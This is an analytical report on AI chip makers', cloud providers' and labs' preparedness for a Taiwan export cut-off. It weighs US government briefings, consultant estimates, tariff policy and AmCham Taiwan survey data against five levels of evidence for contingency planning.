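# How technology companies prepare for a Taiwan crisis, and what is publicly known

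## What a Taiwan contingency plan involves and where evidence of one appears

Taiwan is a self-governing island of 23 million people. China claims it and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, including nearly all of those that train and run AI systems, and almost all of them come from one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A Taiwan contingency is an event that stops or sharply reduces exports from the island, such as a Chinese quarantine, blockade, missile attack or invasion. The companies that design AI chips, the cloud providers that install them in data centres and the labs that train models on them would all lose their main source of new hardware at about the same time.

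Technology companies seldom publish their contingency plans, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they have planned for a Taiwan crisis. To judge the fragments that do become public, readers need some knowledge of which steps in chipmaking depend on Taiwan, what each kind of crisis would stop, and what a serious plan would include.

### From design to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design file. A chip designer such as Nvidia or AMD pays a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, to manufacture the chip. Over several months, the foundry builds the circuits layer by layer on round silicon wafers, then cuts each wafer into separate processors, called dies.

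To become an AI chip, a bare die needs very fast memory right beside it, and most of that memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory dies into one working part; TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Contract manufacturers then mount the tested packages on boards and build the boards into servers. The largest, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, are Taiwanese, though they also have plants in Mexico, the United States and elsewhere. The servers go to data centres, where cloud providers use them or rent them out, often to AI labs.

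Dependence on Taiwan is heaviest in fabrication and packaging. TSMC took 69.9% of world foundry revenue in 2025, up from 64.4% a year earlier, according to market figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). That share covers chips of every grade. The usual figure for the most advanced chips is over 90%. Kumar's *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (2026) gives this as TSMC's share, while DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) gives it as Taiwan's.

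Taiwan's share of advanced capacity depends on what counts as advanced. Chipmakers label each generation of their process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The research firm TrendForce put Taiwan's share at only 68% in 2023, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan's foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%*, but that figure includes everything from the 16/14-nanometre generation onward. Current AI chips use much newer processes, so the higher figure is the relevant one here.

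TSMC's share also differs slightly from Taiwan's, because TSMC now makes some chips in Arizona. In a New York Times report of December 2026, retold in 三立新聞網's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況*, the industry analyst Handel Jones estimated Arizona's output at about 30,000 wafers a month on a 4-nanometre process. Taiwan produces 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month. Jones put Arizona at 10% to 12% of TSMC's supply, which would leave Taiwan with roughly four-fifths of the world's most advanced production. TSMC will start moving equipment into its second Arizona fab (chip factory) in the last quarter of 2026 and into a third in September 2027, according to Monica Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. But Taiwanese rules require TSMC's overseas plants to stay at least one process generation behind those in Taiwan.

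Packaging is the tighter constraint. TSMC has about 95% of the advanced packaging market, according to 蕃新聞's *AI命脈掌握在台灣！《紐時》揭台積電先進封裝獨霸95％ 美對台依賴達空前* (2026), which summarizes an earlier New York Times report. The United States has about 3% of all chip packaging, according to an industry association figure cited in ETtoday's *AI真正「關鍵環節」曝光 紐時：美國更依賴台積電了* (2026). Crucial packaging steps for Blackwell, an Nvidia AI chip that TSMC makes partly in Arizona, were still done offshore in July 2026, according to James's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (2026). In December the Arizona plant's output was still going back to Taiwan for packaging. If exports from Taiwan stopped now, there would be nowhere to package most of the dies made in Arizona.

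TSMC aims to offer CoWoS in Arizona by 2029. In June 2026 it also signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company, to expand capacity there, according to Joseph Chen's *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (2026).

### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, defines a quarantine as an operation led by law enforcement to control sea or air traffic in an area. In the milder of two CSIS scenarios, China announces new customs rules for ships bound for Taiwan, gives 48 hours' notice, concentrates on one main port and begins to stand down after about a week. The larger scenario lasts more than two weeks. Ships that file the Chinese paperwork can generally get through, because China is not trying to seal Taiwan off.

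A chip buyer might notice little at first, because both scenarios concern shipping and finished chips mostly leave by air. But CSIS notes that China could include air traffic or single out particular goods. *The Taiwan scenarios 1* (2025), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, describes a quarantine in which China's coast guard asserts a right to block certain exports as well as imports.

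A blockade is a military campaign to cut off traffic. In *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, Lin, Hart and colleagues describe three versions: one that opens with missile strikes, one that relies on sea mines, and a limited one with neither. All three close air and sea routes, so chip exports would stop almost at once. In the version with missile strikes, which they consider the most plausible, China is prepared to continue the blockade for months.

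A blockade might also stop the fabs by cutting off their power. Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy. Lin and colleagues cite reports that it has less than two months of coal and gas in reserve. According to a Taiwan News account of CSIS research, gas would run out within 10 days in most cases, while oil and coal would last 7 to 20 weeks. In *Lights Out?*, Cancian and Heginbotham describe 26 war games that CSIS ran on a blockade. According to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025), the researchers concluded that electricity production might fall to 20% of its normal level, which would stop all manufacturing, including chipmaking. Outcomes varied widely, though. In one game, Taiwan had hardened its grid, the United States acted more aggressively, enough merchant ships got through, and the island could meet most of its demand for power.

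If China invaded Taiwan, or only attacked the fabs with missiles, nobody could reliably predict how long the loss of production would last. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new fab takes two to three years to build. That is in peacetime, with suppliers working normally. Even if China won quickly, the existing plants might not be usable. Kumar recounts reports that ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, can disable them remotely, and that the US government has considered evacuating TSMC's engineers.

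A Bloomberg Economics model, described in The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan* in 2024, assumes that production of advanced electronics would fall by 60% in a blockade and by 85% in a war, because a war would also cut off much of South Korea's output. In a February 2026 update, Bloomberg put the cost of a war at $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output, as Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* reported. These are market-wide assumptions, and no company can read its own losses directly from them. But they show why a company's claim to have a Taiwan plan means little until it says which event the plan is for. Three months of spare chips would outlast either of the CSIS quarantine scenarios, cover part of a long blockade, and barely matter after an invasion.

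### What a serious plan would contain

Any company's Taiwan contingency plan should have the same few parts, but what each part involves depends on whether the company sells chips, houses them in data centers, or only uses them.

| Part of the plan | Chip designer | Cloud provider | AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Signs that tell it to fly finished chips out of Taiwan | Signs that tell it to stop promising new capacity | Signs that tell it to assume later deliveries will not come |
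| Staff safety | Engineers who work alongside TSMC | Hardware buyers and any data-centre crews on the island | Visiting staff, if any |
| Inventory | Finished chips and spare dies held outside Taiwan | Spare servers and repair parts | Firm rights to computing power already running |
| Other manufacturers | A version of the chip ready for Samsung or Intel to make | Chips of its own from a foundry outside Taiwan | Software that runs on chips made outside Taiwan |
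| Rationing | Which customers get the last stock | How much goes to its own products and how much to tenants | How much goes to training and how much to users |

Deciding when to trigger a plan is difficult. US and Taiwanese military officials have warned that China could impose a blockade within "a matter of hours", according to *Taiwan*, a chapter by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The commission adds that large unannounced drills make real preparations harder to spot. Risk consultants who advise Japanese companies in Taiwan have trouble determining exactly when to evacuate staff, TaiwanPlus reported in *Japanese Companies in Taiwan Paying More Attention to Risk of War*. The 48 hours' notice in the CSIS quarantine scenario would be enough to load some aircraft but not to build up a stock, so any inventory a company means to rely on has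 to be in place already.

Staff safety is the easiest part of a contingency plan to write down. The German Institute Taipei, Germany's mission on the island, has a checklist for businesses that includes food and water for the office, and cash for salaries and airline tickets in case electronic payments fail. A company could complete the checklist without knowing where it would get its next chips.

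Arranging for other manufacturers is the slowest part of a plan. Getting a chip to work on a new foundry's process takes years, according to Stratechery, so a company has to do this before a crisis. An AI lab that can switch between Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips is less exposed to any one seller, but it still depends on TSMC, which makes all three.

Rationing chips gets less attention than building new factories, but it might matter more in a long cut-off. Chips already in data centres would keep running, but companies would be unable to add more and would gradually lose the ability to replace parts that fail. A cloud provider would have to choose between its own products and its paying customers, probably within days and with poor information, and its contracts may not settle the matter. A serious plan specifies who makes that choice, who their deputy is, and what they may do without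 waiting for the board.

### Five levels of evidence

Almost no outsider will see a document like that. What can be seen falls into five levels.

1. **The risk is named.** A company tells investors that conflict over Taiwan could interrupt its supply of chips.
2. **A plan is claimed.** About 46% of companies in a 2026 survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan said they were revising their business continuity plans, according to Free Malaysia Today's *More firms prepare emergency plans in Taiwan as security concerns rise* (2026).
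3. **The plan is exercised.** Executives spend a day taking decisions as an invented blockade unfolds.
4. **Money is committed.** A chip designer pays for production at a fab in Arizona.
5. **The measure would work without Taiwan.** The same designer can have its chip made, packaged and tested, in volume, with nothing crossing the Taiwan Strait.

A company need not reach these levels in order. It can spend billions on a second source without rehearsing a crisis, or rehearse every year and buy nothing. Most of the argument is about the difference between the last two levels, since a wafer made in Arizona but flown to Taiwan for packaging meets the fourth and fails the fifth. Spending is also weak evidence of motive, because a company may buy American chips because of tariffs or because TSMC's Taiwanese plants are full. Stratechery argues that companies will rarely pay to insure against a geopolitical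 risk that may never materialise, and that shortages are more likely to push them towards other foundries. The motive hardly affects resilience, but it matters to anyone citing the purchase as proof of a Taiwan plan.

### Where the evidence comes from

Press reports based on unnamed officials are the main public source on private meetings. They provide nearly everything publicly known about the US government's warnings to chip executives and about a confidential 2022 industry study. Such reports can establish that executives heard a warning, but they are much weaker evidence of what the companies did next, which the officials may not know. Officials who spent years urging companies to move production may also have reason to remember those companies as complacent.

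Surveys cover many companies at once but report only totals, without naming the companies. The chamber's survey covers companies that operate in Taiwan, and a respondent that says it is "revising" its plan may only be updating a phone list. A named executive speaks for a specific company, but usually to investors, customers or politicians the executive would like to reassure. Outsiders cannot check an executive's remarks if they don't include a date, a quantity or a supplier's name.

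Securities filings are the most careful of these sources, but readers often rely on the wrong part of them, the passages called risk factors. In these passages, US rules require a public company to describe the material factors that make its shares risky. The passages also serve as a legal defense, because a 1995 law gives a company some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong if it accompanied them with meaningful warnings. That protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, but the company can be liable for omitting a material risk in that sale, so its lawyers still have a strong reason to mention Taiwan.

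A company could publish the same risk-factor warning about Taiwan whether it had a detailed contingency plan or none. A warning that mentions no preparations does not mean the company has made none, because the staff of the US securities regulator have long discouraged companies from softening risk factors by describing how they manage the risk. Better evidence is usually elsewhere in the same filing, in the figures for inventory and purchase commitments and in the names and locations of the manufacturers.

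## Government warnings to chip executives and the industry's confidential study

At least twice between 2021 and 2023, US officials gave the heads of large American chip companies classified briefings on the danger to Taiwan. Most of what the public knows about those meetings comes from a February 2026 New York Times investigation, Tripp Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. Mickle reviewed documents, visited chip plants and interviewed more than 60 people in government and the technology industry, according to a summary on SemiWiki, a semiconductor forum. Mickle names few of them. He usually says how many people described an event, from two for some private conversations to seven for the first briefing, but seldom whether they were officials or worked for the companies.

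### The first briefing, and the executives' doubts

In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who then commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee that the threat to Taiwan was "manifest during this decade", and specifically within six years. His testimony is the origin of the year 2027, which appears in almost every later account. The US military believed that Xi Jinping, China's president, wanted his army to be ready to take Taiwan by then, which is different from predicting that it would attack. Many defense planners doubted that China could move so quickly.

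In the fall of 2021, the White House summoned top chip executives, including Intel's chief executive Pat Gelsinger, to a classified briefing, where officials warned that a blockade or an invasion of Taiwan could halt chip manufacturing. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, counted the country's reliance on Taiwanese chips among its greatest vulnerabilities. He wanted the industry to recognize the risk and to support building fabs in the United States, for which Biden was seeking about $50 billion in subsidies.

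According to Mickle, the executives were sceptical. They had already seen much of the information in the press, and they asked why Xi would take Taiwan if that would damage China's own economy. They doubted that a cut-off would happen, but neither objection was about how much it would hurt their companies. People who think an event is very unlikely may not spend much on preparing for it, even if it would be very harmful.

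In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the White House held a call with executives about new limits on chip sales to Russia. Sullivan told them the invasion showed that countries would seize territory even if it hurt their own economies. He suggested that anyone who still doubted this should reconsider, and he encouraged the industry to study its exposure to Taiwan.

### What McKinsey told the industry

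After the call, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chip companies' trade group, hired the consulting firm McKinsey to find out what would happen if companies couldn't get chips from Taiwan. The roughly 20-page report was for SIA members only, and the press didn't report its contents until Mickle described them four years later.

McKinsey estimated that US output would fall by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, in the worst economic crisis since the Great Depression, and that China's would fall by 16%, or $2.8 trillion. This supported the executives' argument that taking Taiwan would damage China's economy, but after Russia invaded Ukraine they had less reason to think the damage would stop Xi. McKinsey also calculated that about $10 trillion of the world's output relied on Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war would cost about the same amount, but McKinsey's figure includes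 all the output that relied on Taiwan, not just what would be lost.

Bloomberg Economics estimated smaller losses in its February 2026 report, which Insurance Journal (2026) republished. Its economists modelled disrupted trade and a shock to financial markets as well as a chip shortage.

| | McKinsey, 2022 | Bloomberg blockade scenario, 2026 | Bloomberg war scenario, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Companies can't get chips from Taiwan | China closes the air and sea routes for a year | The US and China fight, with the cost counted over a year |
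| US output | −11% | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| China's output | −16% | −8.9% | −11% |
| World output | No figure published | −5.3% | −9.6% |

The blockade scenario is the closest match to McKinsey's question because it cuts off the chips without a war. McKinsey's estimate of the US loss is more than three times Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade. Outsiders can't trace the difference because McKinsey's method isn't public, but one likely source is the assumption about how much production stops when a single part is missing. Bloomberg's economists assume that output falls only in line with the supply of chips. They estimate that if all production that depends on chips stopped instead, a war would reduce world output by more than 15%.

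The two estimates may also assume different shares of chip production for Taiwan. Bloomberg's economists start from 2024 capacity data in which Taiwan makes 62% of cutting-edge logic chips. That group is broader than the most advanced chips, of which Taiwan is usually said to make about 90%. A company that buys only AI chips would lose far more of its supply than the average electronics maker in the model.

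Tom's Hardware's *US gov't warned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, Tim Cook, and Lisa Su* argues that McKinsey's 11% figure must have grown since 2022, because AI spending now supports the US economy. Bloomberg's numbers give this some support. Its earlier estimate, reprinted in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, put the combined market value of TSMC's 20 largest customers at about $7.4 trillion, while the 2026 version put the ten largest alone at $14 trillion. Bloomberg's economists acknowledge that a crash in AI shares and investment could push the US loss above their estimate.

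The estimate that SIA members received in 2022 was the more alarming of the two, whether or not it was the more accurate. If those companies then did little to prepare, the reason can't be that their own consultants had predicted a small loss.

McKinsey found that many of the biggest US tech companies would have enough chips to operate for several months before their businesses broke down, but Bloomberg's economists expect a blockade to exhaust chip inventories "within weeks". Both could be right, since Bloomberg's estimate covers manufacturers around the world and McKinsey's covers some very large buyers, which can afford to hold more chips.

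But Mickle does not say which companies had the chips, why they held them, how many months the stock would last, or whether it was already outside Taiwan. In 2022 any electronics company had good commercial reasons to keep more chips in stock after the pandemic shortage. The study also predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and several months' supply of phone and laptop processors that year is weak evidence of how many AI chips companies hold in 2026.

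### Subsidies, and a second warning

In August 2022 Biden signed the CHIPS Act, which gave Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo $50 billion to subsidize American chipmaking. Manufacturers responded quickly. Intel promised to expand in Arizona and invest up to $100 billion in Ohio, Samsung pledged $45 billion for two factories in Texas, and TSMC added to its plans for Arizona. Raimondo said the country would be able to make a fifth of the world's advanced chips by 2030.

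Finding buyers for those chips was harder. Apple, Nvidia and others had committed to buy enough chips to justify three TSMC plants in Arizona, but not the three more TSMC had planned, three people told Mickle. Intel and Samsung had no purchase commitments for their new plants. American chips cost over 25% more, and the industry doubted that Intel or Samsung could catch up with TSMC's technology.

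Raimondo, frustrated, asked the heads of the intelligence agencies to talk to the buyers directly. In July 2023 Tim Cook of Apple, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD attended a briefing in a secure room in Silicon Valley, and Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm joined by video. William Burns, the director of the CIA, and Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, told them that China's military spending could mean a move on Taiwan in 2027. Cook told officials afterwards that he slept "with one eye open".

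The date had already been public for two years, since Davidson's testimony. According to Tom's Hardware, the news was that intelligence chiefs had warned the most exposed companies directly. Those companies were chip designers and Apple. Mickle names no cloud provider or AI lab among those briefed, although such companies use most of the AI chips that TSMC makes. They may have had their own briefings or heard the same warning from Nvidia, but there is no public account of either.

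The four companies still didn't place significant new orders for American chips, according to six people close to the industry. Without customers, Intel and Samsung couldn't fulfil their CHIPS Act contracts, and the government cut their grants by a combined $2.3 billion. Tom's Hardware overstates this when it says the two lost out on the grants. In 2025, Intel was still due $8.9 billion. Because the contracts also had conditions other than having customers, the cut is only a rough measure of how weak demand was, but it is more reliable evidence than anyone's recollection of a meeting.

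### From subsidies to tariffs

President Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing" and preferred to threaten tariffs. That month his nominee for commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave TSMC's C.C. Wei two options, either to invest in Intel and run its factories or to build more TSMC plants in the United States. Around the same time, Huang heard from Trump that chip tariffs were coming, and that the reason was the danger of relying on Taiwanese factories.

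Two people told Mickle that Wei and Huang, who are close, talked over their problems. Wei didn't want the burden of Intel's factories, and Huang didn't want tariffs cutting into Nvidia's profits. They agreed that Nvidia would buy more chips made in Arizona, which would let TSMC build more plants there. Within a few weeks, Wei told Lutnick that TSMC would invest another $100 billion.

Nvidia made its decision about a year and a half after the CIA briefing, but within weeks of a tariff threat. The briefing may have made Huang more receptive. But by this account the two men were solving a problem of cost and politics, so the purchase is weak evidence that Nvidia had a Taiwan contingency plan.

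Other companies followed in 2025. Cook promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States, and Su and Amon promised to make more chips there. The government took a 10% stake in Intel in exchange for the $8.9 billion, and Nvidia then invested $5 billion in the company. Mickle reports fear of an attack on Taiwan as the buyer's motive only for Tesla's order from Samsung's Texas plant.

At an SIA meeting in a Washington hotel in September 2025, Lutnick told top chip executives that the administration wanted them to buy 50% of their semiconductors from American plants, and that companies that didn't would pay a 100% tariff, according to four people who attended. He then made the same threat to Taiwan, which led to a deal that let Taiwanese chip companies avoid some US tariffs if they planned to produce in the United States. Taiwanese chip and technology companies committed to a further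 $150 billion of investment, and Taiwan committed to $250 billion in credit guarantees.

### What the pressure had produced by late 2026

The tariff that the United States imposed in January 2026 was far milder than the one Lutnick had threatened. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) explains that the 25% tariff covers only logic chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth, along with some of the machines that contain them. Those ranges match AI chips fairly closely, but the tariff exempts chips bound for American data centres, where US cloud providers and AI labs install much of their hardware.

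The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a blockade of Taiwan would be "an economic apocalypse". The administration evidently believed the danger was real but still chose not to charge the fastest-growing group of buyers for depending on the island.

The exemption is provisional. The Commerce Department was due to report by July 1 on whether to keep it, but had published nothing by late August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that removing it would cost the US economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The group has an interest in a high estimate, but a tariff severe enough to change where companies buy AI chips would also slow the data-centre construction that the government wants.

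In September Lutnick confirmed that more chip tariffs were coming, with relief for companies that build in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Politico had reported the week before that one option would extend the duties to finished goods such as laptops and data-centre servers. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that on December 4, after a groundbreaking ceremony at TSMC's Arizona site, Trump warned that companies without US production could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry.

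The same ceremony led to a disagreement over the size of TSMC's investment. Stimson's *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (2026) reported that day that Wei had announced another $100 billion, which would bring the total to $365 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that Wei had already mentioned this $100 billion in July and that the official total was still $265 billion, according to 凤凰网's *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (2026). A White House official stood by the $365 billion figure. Even $265 billion is $100 billion more than the roughly $165 billion that MacRumors' *Tim Cook Warned by CIA That China Could Move on Taiwan* (2026) gave in February.

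Officials' forecasts of American production are even more ambitious. Trump said in July that 40% to 60% of chip manufacturing would be in the United States before the end of his term, according to TechNews' *川普再提台灣，稱卸任前 40% 至 60% 晶片製造落腳美國* (2026). His term ends in January 2029. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand* reported that Lutnick said on December 6 that American plants would supply half of the chips the country uses, up from less than 2% when Trump took office. The article gave no date for reaching half.

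SEMI, a global chip industry association, expected much less. It projected, in figures Mickle cites, that the United States would increase its capacity by 50% by 2030 and still have only 10% of world production, about the same as in 2020, because other countries are building too. Lutnick's figure is a share of American consumption and SEMI's is a share of world output, so they don't directly conflict. But with 10% of world production, the United States could meet half its own demand only if it used no more than 20% of the world's chips and exported none. SEMI made its projection before TSMC's latest $100 billion commitment, though few fabs that start construction now will produce much before 2030.

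The most recent US pressure is on South Korea. In early December the US Trade Representative proposed considering extra duties of up to 25% on Korean products, partly because two companies there make more than 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. The notice didn't name them, but Lee identifies them as Samsung and SK Hynix. SK Hynix is building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package the memory that AI chips use, with mass production due in the second half of 2029.

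A chip buyer worried about Taiwan might reasonably turn to Samsung's factories in South Korea, but such duties could penalize that choice. The U.S. government wants chips made in the United States, not just outside Taiwan.

### Missing orders and missing plans

Mickle concludes that executives were so focused on competition and profit margins that Taiwan was "an afterthought". The evidence is mostly about orders for American-made chips, which reflect only one part of a contingency plan, the search for other manufacturers. A company could have moved finished chips out of Taiwan, decided who would get the last of them and arranged to evacuate its engineers without ordering anything from Intel. Raimondo's department was trying to fill American factories and had no particular reason to ask about these other preparations.

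The companies' record on orders is mixed. Apple, Nvidia and others had committed to enough Arizona production to justify three plants, which is substantial spending whatever their reasons. Their refusal to buy from Intel and Samsung may also be less damning than it looks, because an order with Intel gives a chip designer no security if the designer believes Intel can't make its chip well enough to sell. Earlier orders in Arizona would not have made AI chips independent of Taiwan, since the dies would still have gone back there for packaging.

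Nobody quoted in Mickle's article says whether any company has a plan for losing Taiwan. John Neuffer, the SIA's chief executive, spoke about where factories are, telling Mickle that the industry was "unquestionably in a better position" than a few years earlier and that new factories take time. Intel said it was encouraged by early feedback from potential customers. A White House spokesman called reshoring a top priority for Trump. TSMC and Nvidia declined to comment, and the syndicated text of the article includes no reply from Apple, AMD or Qualcomm about the briefings.

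By the five levels of evidence, the executives plainly knew of the risk, because their own government and then their own consultants had told them about it. The reporting doesn't mention any company claiming to have a plan or running an exercise. Large investments came only in 2025, and tariffs explain most of them better than fear of a blockade does. None of the measures Mickle describes would have maintained the supply of AI chips without Taiwan.

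Secrecy can't explain all of these gaps. Preparing a second manufacturer takes contracts, engineers and test chips, so a company can't keep it to itself as it could an evacuation list or a stock of chips. Intel, Samsung and the Commerce Department were all looking for such customers in 2023 and 2024, and they would have known if a large one had signed up for the new American plants. The companies in the July 2023 briefing may have been ready for the first months of a cut-off, while their stocks lasted, but they had not arranged an American alternative to TSMC for the years after that. The reporting doesn't rule out work at Samsung's plants in South Korea.

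## What company surveys show

The people Mickle interviewed talked mostly about chip orders. Companies have answered surveys directly about their contingency plans, but most of those surveyed are not the largest buyers of AI chips. The longest series of surveys comes from the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan (AmCham Taiwan), which has reported on its members' plans five times since August 2022. In the latest survey, 46% of companies were revising their business continuity plans. Press reports compared this with 40% a year earlier, which makes preparation appear to be growing.

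### Five surveys and four wordings

The series began after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in early August 2022 and China responded with missile launches and naval drills around the island. AmCham Taiwan (2022) sent its members a short questionnaire, and 126 of 529 replied. The chamber's release doesn't mention continuity plans; the 40% figure for that month comes from a Reuters story published by Fox Business, *Chip industry rethinks Taiwan risk after Pelosi visit but options limited* (2022). The later figures come from the survey the chamber runs every November and December and publishes early the next year.

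| Survey | Fieldwork | Replies | What companies reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 8–17 August 2022 | 126 of 529 | Revising, or about to revise, crisis or continuity plans in Taiwan | 40% |
| 2023 | 15 November–16 December 2022 | 214 of 437 | Have revised, or plan to revise, continuity plans for the new geopolitical climate | 47% |
| 2024 | 20 November–15 December 2023 | 223 of 444 | Are revising continuity plans for the geopolitical climate | 35% |
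| 2025 | November–December 2024 | 212 of 423 | Are revising continuity plans for the geopolitical climate | 40% |
| 2026 | 18 November–21 December 2025 | 206 of 411 | Are revising continuity plans to bolster resilience | 46% |

The highest share, in AmCham Taiwan's *AmCham 2023 Business Climate Survey* (2023), also has the broadest definition, which includes companies that had finished revising their plans and companies that only intended to start. The 35% in AmCham Taiwan's *AmCham 2024 Business Climate Survey* (2024) covers only companies that were still revising theirs. Some companies may have finished, so the drop between the two surveys may not mean that companies lost interest.

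AmCham Taiwan kept nearly the same wording in its *AmCham 2025 Business Climate Survey* (2025). In its *2026 Business Climate Survey* (2026), it dropped the reference to geopolitics and described companies as revising their plans "to bolster resilience", which in Taiwan could also mean preparing for earthquakes, typhoons, cyberattacks or power cuts. Some of these differences may come from the chamber's summaries rather than its questionnaires. Wu's *Survey snapshot* (2024) describes the 2024 answers as steps to reduce the impact of possible future disruption, which is broader than the chamber's version.

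None of these wordings measures how many companies have a plan. A company would not be "revising" its plan if the plan was finished and needed no changes, or if it had never thought about the subject. The share revising a plan could even fall to zero the year after every member completed an excellent one. A company that says it is revising its plan also may not actually have one.

### The rise from 40% to 46%

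The increase between the last two surveys is about ten companies, from roughly 85 of 212 to 95 of 206. Half the members didn't reply in either year, so a small difference in which members replied could explain some or all of the change.

The chamber heard from 206 of the 411 eligible companies. If those 206 were a random sample, the share of all eligible members revising their plans would be between 41% and 51%, with 95% confidence. The standard formula for the margin of error, 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 206), gives 6.8 percentage points either way, but it assumes a very large population. Because half of the eligible companies answered, the usual correction for a small population multiplies that margin by √((411 − 206) ÷ (411 − 1)), about 0.71, which reduces it to 4.8 points.

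Because both surveys have sampling error, the margin on the difference between 40% and 46% is about 9.5 points without the correction and 6.7 points with it. The six-point rise is smaller than either, so chance alone could explain it. Many of the same companies probably replied in both years, which would make a real change easier to detect, but the chamber doesn't publish the answers in a way that lets outsiders match them. The new wording could also account for a few points of the rise.

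The 11-point rise from 35% in the 2024 survey is harder to dismiss, because it exceeds the margin of error on that difference both without the correction (9.2 points) and with it (6.5 points). Unless the change of wording produced the increase, more members were probably revising their plans in late 2025 than two years earlier. However, 35% is the lowest figure in the series, so any comparison that starts there will show an increase.

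All these margins are valid only if the companies that replied resemble the ones that didn't, which nobody outside the chamber can check. The true share for 2026 could be as low as 23%, if none of the 205 members that didn't reply was revising its plan, or as high as 73%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but a manager who worries about the Taiwan Strait might be more inclined to answer the survey, or less inclined if head office has told staff not to discuss it.

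### The chamber's optimistic reading

In the 2026 survey, 36% of companies also said they were readjusting their supply chains, and 27% said they weren't currently taking any action to strengthen their resilience in Taiwan. The three shares add up to more than 100% because companies could choose several answers, and at least 9% must have been both revising plans and readjusting supply chains. AmCham Taiwan's *Business Climate Survey* (2026), the slides for the chamber's press conference, labels the 27% as "Not Taking Action Yet", although the published results include no evidence that these companies intend to start.

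According to Wu, only 23% were readjusting supply chains in the 2024 survey, so that share has grown slightly more than the share revising plans. Besides fear of a blockade, the increase may also reflect the new tariffs that the United States introduced on Taiwanese goods in 2025. A quarter of the members indirectly affected by the tariffs told the chamber that they were reconfiguring supply chains in response.

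Members ranked national security as the top risk to their operations and cross-strait relations second. But only 7% reported significant disruption from tensions in the strait during 2025, while 10% reported moderate disruption, 48% minor disruption and 35% none.

The chamber attributes this gap between fear and damage to better preparation. Its chair, Anita Chen, told reporters that companies were "getting better at managing these risks", according to Taiwan News. She wrote in the survey's foreword that members had "inoculated their operations with solid continuity plans". AmCham Taiwan's press release, *Taiwan Has Moved “From Flashpoint to Frontier”* (2026), described the 46% who were "revising" their plans as "strengthening" them.

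The published results don't support that reading, because they don't measure how good companies' plans are. China held drills around Taiwan in 2025 but didn't cut off the island's exports, so even a company with no plan could have got through the year with minor disruption. The share reporting significant disruption was also 7% in 2024, according to AmCham Taiwan's *2025 Business Climate Survey* (2025), so it hadn't improved, though the share reporting no disruption had risen by nine points.

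The larger fall in reported disruption came earlier, and planning may have had little to do with it. In the survey of late 2022, 33% of members said the tensions had significantly disrupted their operations, and Insurance Journal reported that the most common cause was concern or a change of policy at their global headquarters. In August 2022, headquarters had caused nearly half of the disruption, while higher shipping and insurance costs and supply delays accounted for a third. One member quoted in AmCham Taiwan's *Border Restrictions Remain Biggest Concern* (2022) said the main short-term effect had been attention from the company's global or regional security office, including a temporary ban on travel to Taiwan. If head offices have since got used to Chinese drills, their Taiwan offices would report less disruption even without any preparation.

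AmCham Taiwan also has reasons to prefer the optimistic explanation. It represents companies that have invested in Taiwan and uses the survey in its lobbying. Its August 2022 invitation to members to take part, *Voluntary Flash Survey on Business Implications of Taiwan Strait Tension* (2022), listed three aims, one of which was to "dispel external misperceptions". It has also run a resilience programme for members since late 2025, which Chen mentioned in an interview posted on Dailymotion. The 2026 survey's sponsors include Dun & Bradstreet, which sells data for managing business risk, and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. These interests don't cast doubt on the percentages, but they are a good reason to quote them without the chamber's characterisations.

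### Local offices and chip executives

Most of the companies surveyed are small, at least in Taiwan. In the 2026 survey, 64% had 200 or fewer staff, and only 8% had more than 2,000. The most common activities were sales and distribution (39%) and services (37%). Just over half have their headquarters in the United States, and 21% in Taiwan. Respondents are voting members of the chamber, mostly in upper management, according to AmCham Taiwan's *2023 Business Climate Survey Results Show Measured Confidence, Not Complacency* (2023).

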